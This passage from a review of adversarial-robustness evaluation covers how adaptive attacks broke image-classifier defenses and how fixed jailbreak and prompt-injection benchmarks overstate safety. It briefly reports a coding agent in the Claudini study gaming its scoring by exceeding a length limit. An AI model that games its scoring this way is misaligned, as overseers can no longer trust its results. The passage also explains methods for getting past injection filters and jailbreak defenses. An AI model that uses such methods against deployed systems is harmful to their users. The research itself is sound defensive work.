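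Luck explains only part of the 0.2-point difference. The test set is ten times as large as the validation set, so it is also better at identifying the checkpoint that is truly most robust. However, the difference comes from a single training run and could be larger in another. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) tests a method that also relies on held-out images. The method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 52.0% to 52.4% across three random validation sets, so changing the validation images had a slightly larger effect than the one Rice and colleagues measured.

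The 2026 experiment suggests a similar figure. The standard error of a robust accuracy of 55% on 10,000 images is 0.5 points, about twice that of the ordinary CIFAR-10 scores in that experiment. If the gap grows in proportion to the standard error, as it roughly did on CIFAR-10.1, picking the best of 30 adversarially trained models would inflate the score by about a quarter of a point. This assumes that differences between robust models are about as large, relative to sampling error, as differences between ordinary ones. For comparison, the top three CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench in 2021 were 0.7 and 1.3 points apart.

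Comparisons can go wrong by much more if developers choose checkpoints differently for different methods. The paper that introduced TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, reported 56.6% robust accuracy for an early checkpoint that did well on the test set. When Rice and colleagues repeated the training, the best checkpoint reached 55.9%, but the final model reached only 49.4%. They found that the best checkpoint from standard adversarial training reached 57.7% under the same attack. TRADES had appeared to be a substantial improvement mainly because its developers had stopped training early. Most of the benefit of stopping early is real, and the developers could have gotten it by choosing the checkpoint on a validation set instead of the test images.

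Validation sets, however, leave fewer images for training. In the 2023 study, increasing the validation set from 1,000 to 8,000 images reduced robust accuracy from 55.8% to 54.6%. That loss is several times larger than the inflation Rice and colleagues found. This may help explain why developers are tempted to use the test set instead.

Choosing checkpoints on test data has had small effects on scores elsewhere too. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a classifier that flags harmful or rule-breaking text for language models. For each of six tasks, the paper compares the checkpoint chosen on validation data with the one chosen on test data. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The checkpoint chosen on test data was ahead by 0.008 or less on five tasks and by 0.019 on the sixth.

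A validation set is a good substitute for the test set only if it measures the same ability. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of software that detects intrusions into computer systems, found four systems whose developers had used test labels for selection. It also compared graph neural networks with simpler linear models under three selection rules. The graph networks had a large lead when the rule was the lowest validation loss, which was measured only on harmless activity. For six of the ten linear models, that rule selected the first checkpoint tested. The gap was much smaller when the rule was the best test score or the last checkpoint. For adversarially trained models, the equivalent mistake would be to choose a checkpoint by its accuracy on unaltered validation images, which can keep improving while robustness declines.

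### Robust accuracy on new images

Recht and colleagues included the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues in their CIFAR-10 comparison. Its accuracy on unaltered new images was almost exactly what you would predict from its accuracy on the old ones, using the line fitted to the other models. So adversarial training didn't help with the new, harder images, but the model also showed no sign of unusual overfitting to the old ones.

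Croce and colleagues measured robust accuracy on new images by running AutoAttack on RobustBench models with CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, a similar dataset with images from another source. They kept the same limits on the attacker. The models' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a strong positive correlation with their robust accuracy on the other datasets. If selection on the CIFAR-10 test images had produced most of the differences between these models, they would not have ranked similarly on the new images.

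The correlation cannot show whether scores are too high by a few tenths of a point, because inflating every CIFAR-10 score by the same amount would leave it unchanged. CIFAR-10.1 is also too small to measure such a difference, since a robust accuracy of 55% on its 2,000 images has a standard error of 1.1 points. Testing on new images also does not reveal the adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses.

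## Whether fixed or automated attacks can replace attacks built for one defense

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defenses whose developers tested them with their own adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then re-examined thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them.

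They say almost all of the developers had tried adaptive attacks, although they found no such test in three of the thirteen papers. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses to cover different ideas, not at random, and reported on all of them, whatever the outcome. If the choice had been random, a result of thirteen out of thirteen would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 75% to 100%.

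### k-winners-take-all

One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all, the defense that set off RobustBench's automatic warning. Its developers made its output jump after tiny changes to the image so that gradients would be useless. They reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at the 8/255 limit.

They had tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples computed on a separately trained copy of the network. They considered the copy the strongest option for an attacker without access to the model. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks trained from different starting values can differ greatly internally. Even the best attacks of this kind usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy of 50% or less.

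Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated instead of rising, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loash along a random direction from a test image, changing the image by at most 0.1%. Even over this small range, the loss stayed almost flat for a short distance, jumped to a new level and went flat again. The gradient therefore described one tiny plateau and gave no information about where the higher ones were.

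The attack needed the average slope over a wider area, so at each step it drew 20,000 random changes with a standard deviation of 8/255 and combined the results into one direction. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%. Adversarial training alone reaches more than 40% on a network of this kind, so adding k-winners-take-all removed nearly all the robustness from that training.

AutoAttack had left 18.5% accuracy on a network with this defense. The two networks may not be the same model, since the developers reported slightly different accuracies for them. But the difference in computation easily explains the gap, because the new attack evaluated the network about two million times per image, far more than AutoAttack does. Few evaluators would run that many evaluations on every model without first seeing a reason to, such as the plot of the loss.

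### A detector that adds noise

Another of the thirteen, called The Odds are Odd after the title of its paper, tries to detect adversarial examples. Its developers assumed that noise disturbs the classifier's output more on an adversarial example than on an ordinary image. For an image x with predicted class y, the detector takes the logit gap to every other class i, z_i − z_y, and measures how much random noise δ changes it on average:

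Dᵢ(x) = average over δ of [ gapᵢ(x + δ) − gapᵢ(x) ]

If Dᵢ exceeds a threshold for any class, the detector rejects the image.

Suppose an ordinary picture of a dog has a logit of 8 for dog and 3 for cat, a gap of −5. Noise changes the gap to about −4.5, so D is only 0.5. Now suppose PGD alters a picture of a cat until the logits are 30 for dog and 5 for cat. The gap is −25, noise changes it to perhaps −10, and D is 15. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops as soon as dog is slightly ahead, with a gap of perhaps −0.1. A little noise then makes cat the top class again, and D is again large. Standard attacks therefore produce images that the model misclassifies either with far too much confidence or by a margin that noise easily reverses, and the detector catches both kinds.

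The developers had anticipated an attacker who averages over the noise, and they tested PGD with this averaging added. The resulting images withstood noise better, but the classifier was still overconfident about them, so most attacks failed.

Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal of the attack. They picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and searched for an altered image x′ with the same logits, by minimizing

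‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

An image with ordinary logits is neither overconfident nor close to a tie. The classifier was wrong on every image. The detector's developers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%, but it flagged only 17% of these images in its basic version and 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this new objective over the noise, the detector flagged none.

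Each attack would probably have failed against the other defense. Averaging the slope over a wide area still produces overconfident images if the attack maximizes the usual loss. Matching logits does not help against k-winners-take-all if the search follows a gradient that is valid only on one plateau.

### Results for other defenses in the 2020 study

The table shows five more of the thirteen, all tested on CIFAR-10. The limit was about 8/255, except for the first, where it was about 2.5/255.

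| Defense | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | Larger steps, more steps, then a different kind of search |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Removal of operations that made the gradient unstable |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 44% | Gradients computed through the defense's random mixing of images |
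| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Gradients averaged over 40 random masks |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | A separate attack for each wrong class |

The last three defenses kept some robust accuracy, but little or none of it came from each defense's new idea. The network that Mixup Inference is applied to scores 42.5% without it. The other two defenses scored lower than ordinary adversarial training alone.

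Exposing some of these failures did not require much insight. For the ensemble of diverse networks, tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%. AutoAttack chooses its own step size and would probably have revealed much of this weakness. But evaluators had to study the detector and k-winners-take-all before they could attack them properly.

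Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defense. Their evidence is that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses they studied. This is a good argument against relying on any fixed attack suite, but it does not rule out a program that studies each defense and designs a new attack for it.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

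Later defenses have also looked strong under AutoAttack and then lost most of their robust accuracy to an adaptive attack. One is "ensemble everything everywhere", which Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published in 2024. It feeds the network several copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise added, and takes a prediction from each of several layers. To combine the predictions, a step called CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then each class's highest score from that class's scores. It then uses the third-highest remaining value for each class.

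Accuracy stayed high under AutoAttack on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Visual evidence also suggested robustness. When an attacker started from a blank image and changed it without limit toward the class "cat", cat-like features appeared, as researchers had previously seen with robust models.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the model with the official code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. Each attack in rows four to six adds one change to the attack in the row above.

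| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Plain average in place of CrossMax when computing the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the defense's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, different step counts, another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of two adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

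Zhang and colleagues report success rates on CIFAR-100 of 52% for AutoAttack and over 85% for the adaptive attack. Both figures include the roughly 36% of images that the model got wrong without any attack. Among the remaining images, AutoAttack succeeded on about a quarter and the adaptive attack on about four fifths. With only 100 images, the standard error is up to 5 points, far too small to explain the difference.

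The second adaptive attack came from a team that included Croce and Hein, who had built AutoAttack. They used Auto-PGD, one of AutoAttack's components, with three changes. They replaced CrossMax with a mean, averaged over the randomness, and started the search with changes larger than the limit allows, then shrank them. This version left 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.8% for the standard suite, so most of the improvement came from fitting a known algorithm to the defense.

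In fairness to fixed suites, RobustBench excludes models that make random choices, so this defense would never have been on its leaderboard. But a later defense could make the fixed attacks fail in a way that the exclusion rules don't cover.

### The dummy-class defense

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, observed that the same adversarial examples tend to defeat every version of adversarial training. They suspected that requiring an altered image to have the same class as the original is too strict. Their defense gives the network a second set of classes for altered images.

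For a task with K classes, the network has 2K outputs, and output y + K is the dummy class for class y. On CIFAR-10, outputs 1 to 10 are the real classes and 11 to 20 the dummies. In the last part of training, the label for an ordinary cat picture is 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat", while the label for an adversarial cat picture is 100% "dummy cat". When the trained model is in use, a final step subtracts K from any prediction above K, so an image classified as "dummy cat" still counts as a cat.

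Wang and colleagues reported 58.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.74% for standard adversarial training of the same type of network. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 82.9% to 88.8%. The results looked remarkable because, by their own estimate, the best robust accuracy in the field had been improving by about one point a year.

AutoAttack treats an image as an adversarial example if any other output exceeds the one for the correct class:

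z_y − max zᵢ < 0, over all i except y

But this defense gives a wrong final answer only if some other output exceeds both the correct class and its dummy:

max(z_y, z_y+K) − max zᵢ < 0, over all i except y and y + K

Suppose an attack on a cat picture produces logits of 2 for cat, 6 for dummy cat and 1 for dog, the strongest other class. The first expression is 2 − 6 = −4, so the attack has reached its goal. The second is 6 − 1 = 5, and the model still answers "cat". Training has made the dummy class the easiest output to reach, so attacks on the correct class usually lead there. Square Attack has the same goal, so it has the same weakness even though it doesn't use gradients. The model is also deterministic, has working gradients and contains no optimization loop, so none of RobustBench's three exclusions applies.

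Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack that works against both outputs at once. It maximizes

L = α · CE(y) + (1 − α) · CE(y + K)

where CE(j) is the cross-entropy loss with j as the correct class, so that raising it pushes output j down. The weight α depends on which of the two outputs is ahead:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_y+K)))

If the logits for cat and dummy cat are equal, each gets half the weight. As the dummy cat logit rises above the cat logit, more of the weight goes to lowering the dummy. The constant c sets how sharply the weight shifts. Switching abruptly between the two outputs worked less well than shifting gradually, probably because the attack must keep both down. The attack also rescales the logits to avoid rounding errors in the gradient.

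On the CIFAR-10 model with a reported robust accuracy of 58.61%, the attack reduced accuracy to 32.01% after 100 steps. Within three steps, it had already reduced accuracy below AutoAttack's final result. A longer version, which also targets individual wrong classes, reduced accuracy to 29.52% after 1,000 steps.

The accuracies of 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under the new attack may come from more than one trained model. Both appear in the main table of Yu and colleagues, but the 58.61% and the accuracies on unaltered images and under PGD in the same row are identical to averages of three runs that Wang and colleagues had already published. Yu and colleagues may therefore have taken these results from the earlier paper and measured only the new ones. A chart in their paper gives 56.80% for AutoAttack and 26.42% for the new attack on the same kind of model. Accuracy drops by 29 points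 in the table and 30 in the chart, so the finding holds with either pair.

The new attack also reverses the comparison with ordinary adversarial training:

| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Without dummy classes, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.7% | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| MART, a variant of it | 46.7% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
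| Consistency training, another variant | 47.7% | 57.2% | 31.3% |

AutoAttack measured an improvement from dummy classes in all three cases, but robust accuracy with them is at most 40%, below the about 47% that AutoAttack measures without them. A stronger attack might slightly lower the figures without dummy classes, but other attacks on ordinary adversarially trained models have rarely lowered accuracy far below what AutoAttack measures.

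### The developers' own tests of the dummy-class defense

Wang and colleagues were aware of attack overfitting. A version of their defense with stricter labels scored very well under ten-step PGD, the attack used in training, but collapsed under AutoAttack. They concluded that this version had overfitted to PGD and changed the labels. Because AutoAttack had exposed the overfitting, it was more natural to trust the next model that passed it.

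Wang and colleagues also considered an attacker who tries to avoid the dummy classes. For each image, they chose a wrong class at random and ran ten steps of PGD toward it. The defended model's accuracy was 70.2% when the targets were real classes and 70.8% when they were dummies. Its accuracy was lower, at 65.1%, under ordinary PGD, which can succeed with any wrong output, so they concluded that the targeted attack posed no additional danger.

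Their results for standard adversarial training show that the test was too weak to support this conclusion. That model, which has no dummy classes, kept 73.0% accuracy under the targeted attack but only 51.8% under ordinary PGD with the same number of steps. The targeted attack therefore missed adversarial examples that ordinary PGD found for at least 21% of test images. Trying every wrong class in turn, as Tramèr and colleagues recommend and as AutoAttack does, would have been a much stronger test. Even under the weak targeted attack, the dummy-class model scored lower than the model without dummy classes, whereas it scored higher under AutoAttack.

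The threat model was also a problem. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's structure, parameters and gradients but not the final step, which maps dummy classes back to real ones. They argue that this step is not part of the network and that the classes could be paired in any order, so an attacker would have to infer the pairs by querying the model. This would not take long, because CIFAR-10 has only ten pairs, and anyone who can see the network's outputs and the final label learns one whenever the network puts an image in a dummy class.

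Wang and colleagues also describe AutoAttack as a set of "advanced adaptive attacks". Its components adjust their step size to each model, but Athalye and colleagues use the term "adaptive" for attacks that depend on how the defense works. AutoAttack is not adaptive in that sense because it does not take dummy classes into account.

An evaluator could correct this with a small change, replacing each pair of outputs with the larger of the two. The model would then have K outputs again, AutoAttack's success condition would be correct, and the suite could run without modification. However, someone must still read the defense closely enough to see that the change is necessary.

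### Agents that design their own attacks

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether AI agents can build attacks for a particular defense. The agents are language models that read code, write and run programs, and revise them after seeing the results. Carlini and Tramèr, who both worked on the benchmark, had written with colleagues in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

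According to the March 2025 preprint of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) assembled their set of defenses by searching the previous ten years of research literature for defenses with public code. They selected a varied set and kept those they could still run, which gave them 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 from an online course, whose creators had rewritten known defenses to be short and easy to analyze.

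An agent receives the defense's code, a working function that runs the defense, the perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. It has broken the defense if the defense's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. Giving the agent the paper that describes the defense did not help, and sometimes made the agent do worse.

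| Agents | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real-world defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent in each column, March 2025 | 75% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4, published July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents, published July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

These results contradict a literal reading of the 2020 claim, because agents designed successful attacks on about 19 real defenses without a person adapting the attack to each one. They also show that agents in 2025 could not replace an expert. Newer models have probably improved on these scores.

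In the preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on real code in March, got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form and obtained gradients from 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. Most of its failures to obtain a gradient involved a non-differentiable step in the defense. In one case, the agent invented a gradient for such a step that had nothing to do with the defense. When a gradient existed but was misleading, the agent never found out why.

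A defense can survive an agent's attack for reasons unrelated to its robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

The success criterion also limits how high an agent can score. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model trained with standard adversarial training correctly labels 82.9% of unaltered images and 46.7% under AutoAttack. Since 46.7% is more than half of 82.9%, an agent that did as well as AutoAttack on this model would fail. If some of the 51 defenses are about as robust, even a perfect agent could not reach 100%.

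Other features of the benchmark could make the agents look more capable than they are. Researchers had already published attacks on some of the defenses, and the models may have read them in training. Carlini and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because the agents scored low and giving them the published attack hardly helped. The first reason became weaker as the scores rose. Carlini and colleagues also warn that beating an implementation in the benchmark does not definitively break the original defense, since some implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

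*Claudini* (2026) reports that coding agents devised algorithms for attacking language models, mostly by recombining known ideas, and that these outperformed more than 30 published algorithms. The paper proposes automated attack design as the minimum test for any new defense.

### Automated design and frozen attacks

An automated attack can be adaptive, because an agent can study a finished defense and design an attack for it. But if evaluators save the agent's attack program and run it unchanged on the next defense, it becomes a fixed attack, and developers can fit their defenses to it.

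The attack by Yu and colleagues is a good standard test for defenses with one dummy per class. If a developer gave each class two dummies, the attack would lower the scores of the correct class and the first dummy, and the classifier could assign images to the second. On a classifier without dummies, the attack has no output y + K to target.

ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues tested in 2020, is an example. It removes random pixels from an image and then reconstructs the image. Its developers attacked it with BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues had created for earlier defenses with steps that have no gradient. BPDA handled the reconstruction but not the random choice of pixels, and the adversarially trained model kept 50% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random choices, accuracy fell to 32%.

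Updating the suite is a partial solution. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) maintain a ranking of gradient attacks and plan to keep adding new ones. They also advise developers to test defenses with attacks other than the usual ones. New attacks make it harder to keep a defense fitted to the suite, but every attack in an updated suite still predates the next defense.

With agents, evaluators might standardize the procedure instead of the attack, giving the same agent the same budget for each defense. Expense, which had been one of the main arguments for fixed suites, would not be a serious obstacle, since the language models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in March 2025. The scores would be less comparable than AutoAttack's, because a defense could rank higher only because the agent missed its weakness. Developers could also overfit to the agent by revising a defense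 until the agent failed, although this should be harder when the agent designs a new attack after every revision.

### Bugs in attacks and how to find them

Adaptive attacks are new code, often written for a single use, and errors can make them too weak or too strong. The first version of the attack on "ensemble everything everywhere" was too strong because it exceeded the 8/255 limit on changes to each image. It ran in several stages, and each stage measured the limit from the previous stage's result instead of the original image. After k stages, the total change could be as large as k × 8/255, and some images had changed by ten times the limit. Fort, who had helped create the defense, found the error.

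Errors of this kind are easy to detect from the altered images. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues had one program save the images and a separate program test them on the original defense. *AutoAdvExBench* likewise requires agents to submit images, and the benchmark measures the accuracy. The website *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* provides logs of the agents' attempts on each defense. Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or adversarial examples to the developers of all thirteen defenses, and all but one team replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

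A separate test is more important when an agent designs the attack, because the agent may find ways to raise its score without improving the attack. In *Claudini*, one agent ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring, for example by exceeding a length limit. Its apparent gains did not carry over to targets it had not seen.

Bugs that weaken an attack are harder to notice, because they make the defense look robust. Tramèr and colleagues found a possible case in another detector among the thirteen. Its developers had written their own PGD and left out the sign function, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. When the classifier was confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss could be 10⁻⁵ or smaller, so the image hardly changed. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with that loss and more than 32% with a loss on the logits. Such a large difference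 is unusual, so Tramèr and colleagues inspected the code. The developers told them that the omission was intentional.

A more systematic check is to run the attack on a model that is known to have adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues did this for the original evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere". They kept the defended network but replaced and retrained its last layer so that every test image had an adversarial example within the limit. An adequate attack should find one for every image, but the original attack found one for only 60%. A perfect result would have been less informative, because the planted examples may be easier to find than those of the original model.

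## Language model defenses tested on fixed attack prompts

Even a fixed suite of attacks such as AutoAttack computes new perturbations for every model it tests. Many tests of language models instead reuse the same list of prompts that once worked against an earlier model. This is like saving the altered images from a PGD attack on one CIFAR-10 classifier and testing all later classifiers on them.

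The stored prompts usually belong to one of two types of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce content that it should refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a hotel review. Injections are most dangerous when the model is an agent that can pay bills or send messages. For both types, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behavior.

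A stored prompt is both a test point, like a test image, and the fixed output of an attack. A defense may block it because developers trained or selected the defense on that prompt, or because the defense recognizes the attack's style, in which case a reworded version would still succeed. Either way, the attack success rate on stored prompts is low.

### Requests and wrappers

Evaluators can partly separate these explanations by splitting each prompt into the request, which is the harmful task, and the wrapper, which is the attack technique used to present it.

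| | Old wrapper | New wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| **Old request** | Repeats the stored test | Tests whether the defense depends on familiar wrappers |
| **New request** | Tests whether the defense depends on familiar requests | Tests both, but a failure does not reveal the cause |

If a defense blocks 98% of the stored prompts and also 98% of new requests in the old wrappers, its developers have probably not overfitted to the stored requests. But a filter that recognizes only the wrappers' wording would do equally well. Testing the old requests in new wrappers would show whether the defense relies on that wording.

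Like test images, requests can be treated as a sample from a population, but an attacker chooses the wrapper around the request and needs only one that works. Testing on even a large random sample of new wrappers therefore measures their average success rate, which may be far below a skilled attacker's.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared random combinations of jailbreak components with combinations that an experienced tester had put together. They kept the 67 components separate from 360 harmful requests, and counted a combination as a success only if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five risk areas. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations succeeded, compared with 385 of the tester's 500. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. No combination succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the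 test left out attacks that adapt to the model, and Timm and colleagues warn that passing it does not guarantee security.

They also wrote new prompts for published techniques instead of copying the existing ones, because they expected companies to have patched their models against widely circulated prompts. A benchmark made of those prompts would make a model seem more resistant to the underlying techniques than it is.

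Training on a few wrappers can have a similarly narrow effect. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model Qwen3-4B to resist six simple wrappers, then tested it on new tasks in five other wrappers. The average attack success rate was 26.0%, not much below the untrained model's 33.3%.

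A separate experiment added injections from an automated attacker to the training data. The average fell to 19.6%, but the rate for one of the five test wrappers rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The automated attacker had mostly converged on two wrappers, both of which were among the five in the test. This overlap probably explains part of the lower average.

### Fixed and adaptive injections in AutoDojo

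AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent tasks in simulated banking, messaging and travel accounts and plants prompt injections in the data it reads. Its standard injections all use one hand-written wrapper around the injected task. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these with injections that an automated attacker rewrote for each defended agent, changing the wrapper but not the task.

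The attacker had six rounds per target, and its only feedback was how often each attempt succeeded. It was not told which defense it faced, so it was weaker than a fully adaptive attacker.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on five models, using 389 pairs, each made up of a user's task and an injected task. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini. The last column is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed when not under attack.

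| Defense | Approach | Success of fixed injections | Success of adaptive injections | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Adds warnings to the prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
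| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Restricts actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Restricts actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Restricts actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard is a classifier that removes sentences resembling injected instructions. It stopped every fixed injection, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. The adaptive injections did slightly worse than the fixed ones on the undefended agent, so their advantage came from evading the filter rather than from being stronger in general. In the example Ma and colleagues describe, the injection read like ordinary data and contained no explicit instruction, so PIGuard left it in place.

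The effect was smaller on the other four models, where the success rate against PIGuard rose from zero to between 0.8% and 10.5%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, only 0.3% of fixed injections succeeded even without a defense, so almost any defense would have looked excellent in a fixed test on that model.

CaMeL, ROPE and Progent held up better because they do not depend on recognizing an injection. ROPE, for example, blocks a sensitive action if a value in it, such as an account number, comes from untrusted content. Rewording the injection does not change where the value came from. DRIFT also restricts actions, but it relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. The attack success rate against DRIFT more than doubled but stayed low.

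Some of this protection reduced the number of tasks agents completed. With CaMeL, the agent completed only 26.3% of its tasks, and an agent that does little is harder to exploit. Progent lowered task completion by only a few percentage points here, but on a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents using it completed fewer than 7%. ROPE caused a much smaller drop on that benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, which completed 43.3% of tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defense.

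The adaptive rates are probably too low as estimates of what an attacker could achieve:

- The attacker had to submit a new injection even when the fixed one worked better. A real attacker could use whichever succeeded.
- Doubling the number of rounds from six to twelve raised the success rate against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%, so the search had not finished finding weaknesses.
- For DRIFT and Progent, the attacker practiced against a version with a different supporting language model from the one in the final test.

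Four of the six people who built AutoDojo also helped develop ROPE, so an outside team with full knowledge of the defense needs to confirm its good result.

### A comparison with a small adaptive sample

In June 2026, He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive injections on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with seven defenses and with none. For each defense, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the success rates of these attacks averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Across both models, the adaptive attacks' success rate was on average 15.8 percentage points higher.

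The comparison used 420 test cases for the fixed attacks but only 40 for the adaptive ones, because the adaptive attacks took so much computation. He and colleagues also chose the 40 from cases in which a fixed attack had succeeded against the undefended model, so some of the rise could come from easier targets. Taking the highest of six rates also biases the result upward, since a rate of 40% on 40 cases has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points.

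Averages over all the attacks give a fairer comparison, because the undefended model's average shows how much changing the cases and attacks mattered by itself. Without a defense, Qwen3-4B's average barely changed, from 33.3% with fixed attacks to 32.1% with adaptive ones. With PIGuard, it rose from 3.3% to 33.8%, so the filter provided no measurable protection against the adaptive attacks. That 30-point rise is too large to be explained by the small sample. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average also rose much more with PIGuard (from 2.5% to 18.8%) than without a defense (from 13.5% to 14.2%).

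The small sample is a bigger problem for claims that a defense works. He and colleagues propose their own defense, which trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's task. On Qwen3-4B, the best adaptive attack against this defense succeeded in 3 of 40 cases (7.5%). If the 40 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2% to 20%.

Results like PIGuard's are common. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

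### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released a jailbreak test in October 2026 that keeps its attacks secret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a paired design. The test uses 264 harmful requests, called seed prompts, with 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. Each model received the requests in plain form and again inside jailbreak wrappers. Because the requests were the same, a difference in results between the two forms reflects the wrappers rather than the subject of the requests.

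Across eight models with publicly available weights, the share of responses judged unsafe rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Requests about violent crime had the largest increase, from 1.56% to 16.67%. Models nearly always refused these requests when asked directly, so a test of only plain requests would have made them look very safe on this topic.

The increase averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models. The average for all eight was 7.57 points, so the five larger models must have averaged close to zero. An earlier version of the benchmark found an average increase of 19.8 points, but Maple and colleagues caution against reading the drop to 7.57 as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed.

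The 18.65% is an average over eleven attacks, so it does not determine how often at least one would work for an attacker who tried them all. If the attacks all succeeded on the same requests, about 19% of requests would be vulnerable. If their successes were independent, the share would be about 90%. AutoAttack's scores avoid this problem because they are not averages over attacks.

The judges were also unreliable. Maple and colleagues used a group of language models to classify the responses. Checked against human labels, the group missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The 37.9% rate cannot apply to the benchmark's own responses, because the judges would then have flagged at least that share of them, about twice as many as they did. The judges' error rate on the benchmark is therefore unknown, and if it differs between plain and wrapped requests, it also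 distorts the measured increase.

### Models that appeared safer under attack

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. Anyone trying to jailbreak them with an average wrapper from this set would have done better to ask directly. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations and could not determine which was correct:

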